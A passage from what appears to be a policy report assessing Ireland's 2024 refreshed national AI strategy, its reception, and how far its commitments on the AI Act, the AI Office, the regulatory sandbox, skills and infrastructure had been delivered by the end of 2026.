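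The evidence for this optimism was mixed. DETE cited studies by the European Central Bank, the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund. The last two dealt with generative AI, but the central bank's study covered 2011 to 2019, before the technology was widely available. DETE conceded that much of the existing research did not capture generative AI's likely impact, and said it had asked the AI Advisory Council to examine the subject.

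Training was the main response. The refresh lists 528 places on AI courses under two state skills programmes, compared with roughly 900,000 affected jobs, a third of Irish employment. Most workers do not need a specialist course, and Skillnet Ireland, a state training agency, teaches digital skills to more than 13,400 people a year, but that is still few compared with the number of jobs affected. The refresh includes an action to expand training (6E) but does not specify by how much.

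Unions also wanted a plan for people who lose their jobs. The Irish Times' *Policies required to provide for those who lose their jobs* (2023) reports that the Irish Congress of Trade Unions had called for a "just transition" and for preparation for "technological unemployment". DETE promised to discuss a "fair transition" with two bodies that bring government, employers and unions together. One is the National Economic and Social Council, whose members include the heads of three union organisations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026). But these discussions are not among the 35 actions, and no union is a named owner of any action, although business groups jointly own the SME campaign.

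### How people reacted

Early reactions from business and the legal profession were friendly and rarely critical. Dublin Chamber's *Refreshed National AI Strategy* (2024) largely repeated the government's own announcement. Silicon Republic's *Irish Government unveils 'refreshed' national AI strategy* (2024) did much the same, but added a survey finding that very small businesses were less likely than larger ones to embrace AI.

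Pinsent Masons' *Ireland's national AI strategy refresh* credited policies such as the national strategy with Ireland's sixth place in a Stanford University ranking of AI activity per head. It did not show how the strategy had produced that result, and the presence of large American companies is an obvious alternative explanation. It also repeated DETE's mistake about compulsory standards. eolas Magazine's *National AI strategy refreshed following EU AI Act passage* reported two rules that are not in the refresh, one requiring senior managers to approve AI systems and the other making users, not developers, responsible for ethical use.

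The response may have been thin partly because the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment had asked for opinions on how to carry out the AI Act. Its *Public consultation on AI Act submissions received* lists 62 respondents to that 2024 consultation, including Microsoft, the Law Society and the trade union SIPTU. Neither the refresh nor its launch statement mentions a public consultation on the strategy.

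Civil society groups also concentrated on the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in its *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation*, recommended an advisory forum of rights organisations, unions and people affected by AI, such as teachers and actors. The forum would tell regulators about harms they might otherwise miss. In October 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025), the ICCL also asked for more clarity on how the state would decide to use AI in public services and inform those affected. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated* made the broader criticism that Ireland's approach had to rest on human rights as well as competitiveness.

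Deputies raised these concerns with the government in a Dáil debate in February 2025. A Social Democrat objected that policy put business ahead of society, and predicted that "robots will take our jobs". Labour called for legal limits on AI that monitors workers, and another deputy asked whether the government would set up the forum that the civil liberties council wanted. Smyth had said in her opening statement that public trust and guardrails were priorities, and that the government wanted AI to empower workers without replacing them. She pointed to the AI Act as the main safeguard and to training as the main help for workers, and did not propose a forum.

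Business leaders later pressed for faster action on skills. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland cannot adopt passive approach to AI in the workforce* reports that Ibec, the employers' group, told the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister) that employers' contributions to the National Training Fund could help pay for the transition.

A government deputy from Fianna Fáil told the Dáil that the national AI strategy was "an excellent document", but that with such documents "we say the right things and we do not follow through". He had asked every department and agency how it was using AI and had found little initiative, with a few exceptions such as health and the tax authority.

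## What became of the refresh's commitments by the end of 2026

The refresh was Ireland's main statement of AI policy for fifteen months, until the government published *Digital Ireland*, a combined digital and AI strategy to 2030, on 18 February 2026. The new strategy took over most of the refresh's agenda. It has an appendix on progress towards the EU's digital targets but none on the refresh's 35 actions. It is still the best guide to their progress, because anything it lists as a future task was unfinished in February 2026.

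### How Digital Ireland took over

After the 2024 election, the new coalition committed in its programme for government to realising the economic potential of digital technology and AI. The government then combined the two subjects in one strategy. The Department of the Taoiseach, which had led Harnessing Digital since 2022, took the lead on AI as well, so two departments no longer ran overlapping strategies.

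Departments' responsibilities changed less. DETE still leads on the sandbox, the SME campaign, CeADAR and the AI Act. The Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister's department) is to drive the work centrally and report regularly to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy, Trade and Competitiveness. This may ease the old problem of getting results from other departments, since the Taoiseach's department is better placed than DETE to press for them.

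Digital Ireland has 20 objectives and 90 deliverables, each with a lead department and a timeline. This improves on the refresh, which gave no action its own completion date. But 35 of the 78 deliverables in the chapters before the one on skills have only "ongoing" as their timeline. The AI Office of Ireland, a new body to coordinate the country's AI regulators, and the sandbox are also each counted as two deliverables.

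The Government of Ireland wrote that the strategy would build on "significant progress already achieved" under its predecessors, including "AI – Here for Good". A footnote for Harnessing Digital refers readers to the annual progress reports, while the footnote for "AI – Here for Good" links to the 2024 refresh, which mainly lists plans.

The public sees reports to a cabinet committee only if the government publishes them. Departments may also "review and adapt deliverables" during the strategy's lifetime. This is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but the refresh had already dropped several of the 2021 actions without explanation, and the same could happen again. The Department of Public Expenditure's promised annual report on the use of AI across the public service should help.

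### Twelve commitments

In the table, "promised again" means the government listed the work, or a successor to it, as a future task in February 2026. Departments may have met some of the new dates since then.

| Commitment in the refresh | What was done, and when | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in implementing the AI Act (2A) | Regulators designated in 2025; Irish Act signed and AI Office established in July 2026 | Partly delivered |
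| Establish a regulatory sandbox (3H) | Legal power created in July 2026; first phase due in 2026 | Promised again |
| Study AI's effects on key sectors (3A) | Strategy for AI adoption by sector due in late 2026 | Promised again |
| Run a national campaign for SMEs (3C) | Launch due in early 2026 | Promised again |
| Examine options for expanding CeADAR (3F) | Money allocated; expansion "ongoing" | Partly delivered |
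| Publish guidelines on AI in the public service (4A) | Published in 2025 | Delivered |
| Create a National AI Research Nexus (5A) | Research centre due in late 2026 and a broader national centre by 2029 | Promised again |
| Update the AI skills study (6A) | New study published by February 2026 | Delivered |
| Add AI literacy to school education | Lessons on generative AI available; more support for teachers to come | Partly delivered |
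| Review computing needs and act on the results (7A) | Supercomputer agreed; computing strategy due in late 2026 | Partly delivered |
| Plan energy supply for large users (7B) | Action plan published in January 2026 | Delivered |
| Assess the cyber risks of AI (7C) | Assessment due in early 2026 | Promised again |

Each of the three delivered commitments was to produce a document, which is the easiest kind of commitment to meet.

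### The AI Act and the AI Office

In 2025 the government designated the regulators that the refresh had left unnamed, spreading the work among existing bodies instead of creating a single AI regulator. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* lists 13 competent authorities, four notifying authorities and nine bodies responsible for fundamental rights. But in May 2026 the AI Office had only a skeleton staff, and legislation was still being prepared to give the office a legal basis and the regulators their powers.

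The government then approved the Bill for publication in mid-June, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). In *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, the parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis (2026) date its publication to 19 June, and their guide to it for members came out four days later. The president signed the Act on 21 July. It has 139 sections, and the Oireachtas had barely a month to consider them. The government was hurrying because much of the EU regulation was to apply from 2 August, although it had known that date for two years.

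The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* brought the Act into operation on 31 July, except for two paragraphs of one definition. The AI Office came into legal existence the same day, according to IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*. The department had announced a day earlier that the office was "established".

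The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) named Paul Byrne as the office's first chief executive. He came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The department expected the office to be operational by 2 August. On 5 August, the Law Society of Ireland's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland’s AI Office* (2026) reported that the minister had approved a chair and six board members. The government therefore met Digital Ireland's August deadline for establishing the office. It is unclear from these appointments whether the office has enough staff to coordinate 13 authorities.

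DETE calls the AI Office independent, and the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) does too, with limits. The office must have regard to government policy, and the minister can give it directions. It needs one minister's approval and another's consent to appoint staff, and its funding comes from sums the minister "may" advance each year. Irish public bodies often work under terms like these, but the terms would allow a government to keep the office weak without changing the law.

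The office also coordinates enforcement of the rules while promoting the technology they apply to, and these two roles could conflict. DETE's announcement says the office will "drive AI innovation and adoption", but the Act gives it the narrower role to "promote and foster AI innovation and literacy". The difference matters because literacy includes knowing when not to use a system.

Existing regulators hold most of the enforcement powers. They can order a firm to correct a breach, and they can prohibit or seize a product. To seek a fine, a regulator refers the case to an independent adjudicator, whose decision takes effect once the High Court confirms it. The AI Office must keep a register of banned practices and serious incidents in Ireland. If the public can consult it, the register could become one of the more useful sources on problems with AI there.

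The verdict is "partly delivered" because some of the work was still unfinished. On 24 July the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, which took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Irish Act, then less than a week old, already needed additions, which DETE promised for the autumn. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* explains. These rules will test Ireland's regulators most, so it is too early to judge whether the country leads in implementing the AI Act.

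### Five years of the sandbox

The sandbox has the longest history of any commitment in the refresh. The government first asked state bodies to investigate the idea in 2021, and the AI Act originally required one to be in operation by 2 August 2026.

Digital Ireland, the Irish government's February 2026 strategy, describes the plans for an AI regulatory sandbox in several ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage the government is to "begin development" of a sandbox in 2026, and in another the sandbox is "commencing" that year. Deliverable 27 is to establish "Phase 1" in 2026, with a focus on SMEs and start-ups, while deliverable 59 treats the sandbox as ongoing work. None of these wordings commits the government to the August deadline, which would have been very difficult to meet if development was only beginning in 2026. The executive summary nevertheless presents "a new AI Regulatory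 Sandbox" as one of the strategy's main offerings to business.

The AI Office was now to run the sandbox, although the office did not yet exist in law. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, presented the Bill to the Dáil in July. The Anglo-Celt reported that the sandbox was to support start-ups and SMEs.

Under section 46 of the Oireachtas Act, the office "may" establish one or more sandboxes, and the minister "may" make regulations for them after consulting other ministers. The regulations could cover how firms apply, what conditions they must accept and how the office monitors them. They could also allow the office to join another country's sandbox, which might be quicker than building one. If a test involves personal data, the Data Protection Commission must help supervise it. The Act gives the sandbox a legal basis that it lacked in 2024 but sets no date for opening it.

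The obligation and its deadline come from EU law. The EU has extended the deadline for member states to 2 August 2027, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The extension took effect six days before the old deadline, so Ireland avoided an obvious breach.

At the end of 2026, the AI Office has the power to run a sandbox and seven months left to open one. DETE's July announcement of the office lists what the office will do but does not mention the sandbox. The delay harms firms less than it would have under the original timetable, because the high-risk rules have been postponed too. But if Ireland opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, firms will have only four months to use it before the first of those rules apply.

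### Help for businesses and workers

Digital Ireland's enterprise deliverables do not include the promised study of AI's effects on key sectors. The Government of Ireland instead promised a strategy for AI adoption in key sectors by the last quarter of 2026, with "ambitious sectoral targets". Such targets would usefully supplement the single national figure of 75%. But the order of the work is odd, because DETE and Enterprise Ireland were to appoint "AI Sector Champions" in the first quarter and produce an adoption roadmap for the agency's client companies in the second, both before the strategy that should guide them.

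The government also admitted that it did not know enough about how businesses use AI. DETE had identified much the same gap in 2024. The government wrote that existing data often arrive too late, and it planned to set up an Observatory for Business AI Readiness by early 2027 to collect more current information.

The SME campaign is the clearest case of a simple task that took too long, since it needed no legislation or new institution. Fifteen months after the refresh, the government listed it for launch in the first quarter of 2026, which left DETE about six weeks. In the meantime, the state supported some small firms through Ireland's four EU-backed digital innovation hubs, which include CeADAR. The hubs had served almost 800 SMEs since 2023 and are to share €23 million in additional funding. The national campaign was meant to reach the many firms that had never heard of the hubs.

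The refresh only promised to "examine options" for expanding CeADAR, but the government has since allocated €50 million over five years to expand the state's technology centres, with a focus on CeADAR and a manufacturing centre. That averages €10 million a year, a third of which would more than double CeADAR's previous core funding of about €2.95 million. Digital Ireland does not say how the money will be divided, and it gives the timeline for the expansion as "ongoing".

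The new skills study from the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, *AI and the Irish Labour Market*, found that AI-related jobs had doubled since 2023 and that 63% of employment in Ireland was exposed to AI. In the refresh, DETE had written that AI was likely to affect about a third of employment. The two figures may measure different things, and exposure does not mean a job will disappear. Still, the refresh's 528 places on AI courses look even smaller against the higher figure.

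Ministers have changed their tone accordingly. They wrote in the foreword to Digital Ireland that technological change "will inevitably bring disruption" and promised to help workers through "potential job displacement". The strategy also cites research showing that women and younger workers are more likely to hold exposed jobs. The expert group on women's careers in AI, which could have examined this problem, was abandoned.

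Lessons on generative AI now exist for primary and secondary schools. In February 2026, the government still listed toolkits and training for teachers as future deliverables, and its work on updating school resources had no end date.

### The public service, research and infrastructure

The public service guidelines, published in 2025, replaced the interim version from before the refresh and include toolkits for public bodies. It is less clear what became of the "safe space" in which staff could experiment with AI. Digital Ireland includes related plans for shared AI tools, an advisory unit to help departments use them, and training for all public servants during 2026, but these were still to come in February.

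No deliverable on enterprise or infrastructure mentions the National AI Research Nexus by name, but two larger projects continue its aim of uniting existing centres. The higher education department and Research Ireland were to establish an "internationally leading" AI research centre in the second half of 2026. DETE and the higher education department are to create a national centre for AI research, technology and infrastructure by 2029 to support "a cohesive and integrated national AI ecosystem". The nexus had no money of its own, so a properly funded centre could achieve more, but it would come five years after the government promised to deal with the fragmentation.

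The state made progress on acquiring computing hardware before it settled its computing strategy. CASPIr, a supercomputer funded jointly by Ireland and the EU, should enter service at the University of Galway in 2027 and will perform more than 15 million billion operations per second. The government calls it "mid-range" and expects it to handle only small-scale AI training. A separate €10 million project, funded equally by Ireland and the European Commission, will give Irish researchers and small firms access to larger machines elsewhere in Europe. The higher education department was due to publish a national strategy for advanced computing only at the end of 2026. Ideally, a review of what researchers and firms need would have come first, as the refresh intended.

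The energy plan of January 2026 sets out how the state will choose a few locations for very large electricity users and connect them to renewable power. This meets the refresh's commitment to plan, although construction is planned for the next decade. The government has also become more open about why the plan is necessary. Digital Ireland includes a forecast, absent from the refresh, that data centres will use more than 30% of the country's electricity by 2034.

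The National Cyber Security Centre was due to publish its assessment of AI's cyber risks in the first quarter of 2026 and new guidance for the public service in the second quarter. The assessment is meant to help public bodies judge an AI system before they buy it. By February 2026, those bodies had been using the general guidelines without the assessment for at least several weeks, and the government was encouraging them to adopt more AI.

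### Scrutiny in parliament

The Oireachtas now has a joint committee on AI, whose report made 85 recommendations. According to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes 85 recommendations*, the committee called on the government to implement its existing rules and strategies and resource them properly. It wanted more training and resources for the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and a sandbox by August 2026. It also rejected the idea that regulation would drive companies away, pointing out that the EU's data protection law had given firms clarity without deterring investment.

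Digital Ireland contains a similar commitment to ensure that digital regulators have sufficient resources. It specifies no sum and gives the timeline as "ongoing", so the committee will find it hard to tell whether the government has kept the commitment. The committee asked for a firm date for the sandbox and did not get one.

The Oireachtas Act gives parliament some new ways to check progress. The AI Office's chief executive must appear before committees when they ask, and the state's auditor will examine the office's accounts. But the chief executive may not question the merits of government policy there, so deputies can ask, for example, whether the sandbox is late, but not whether the government was right to leave it until 2026.

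The office must also send the minister an annual report, which then goes to both houses and onto the office's website. The first report is not due until the end of June 2028 and will cover the period to the end of 2027. The office had only five months to work in 2026, and the Act combines a first period of less than six months with the following year.
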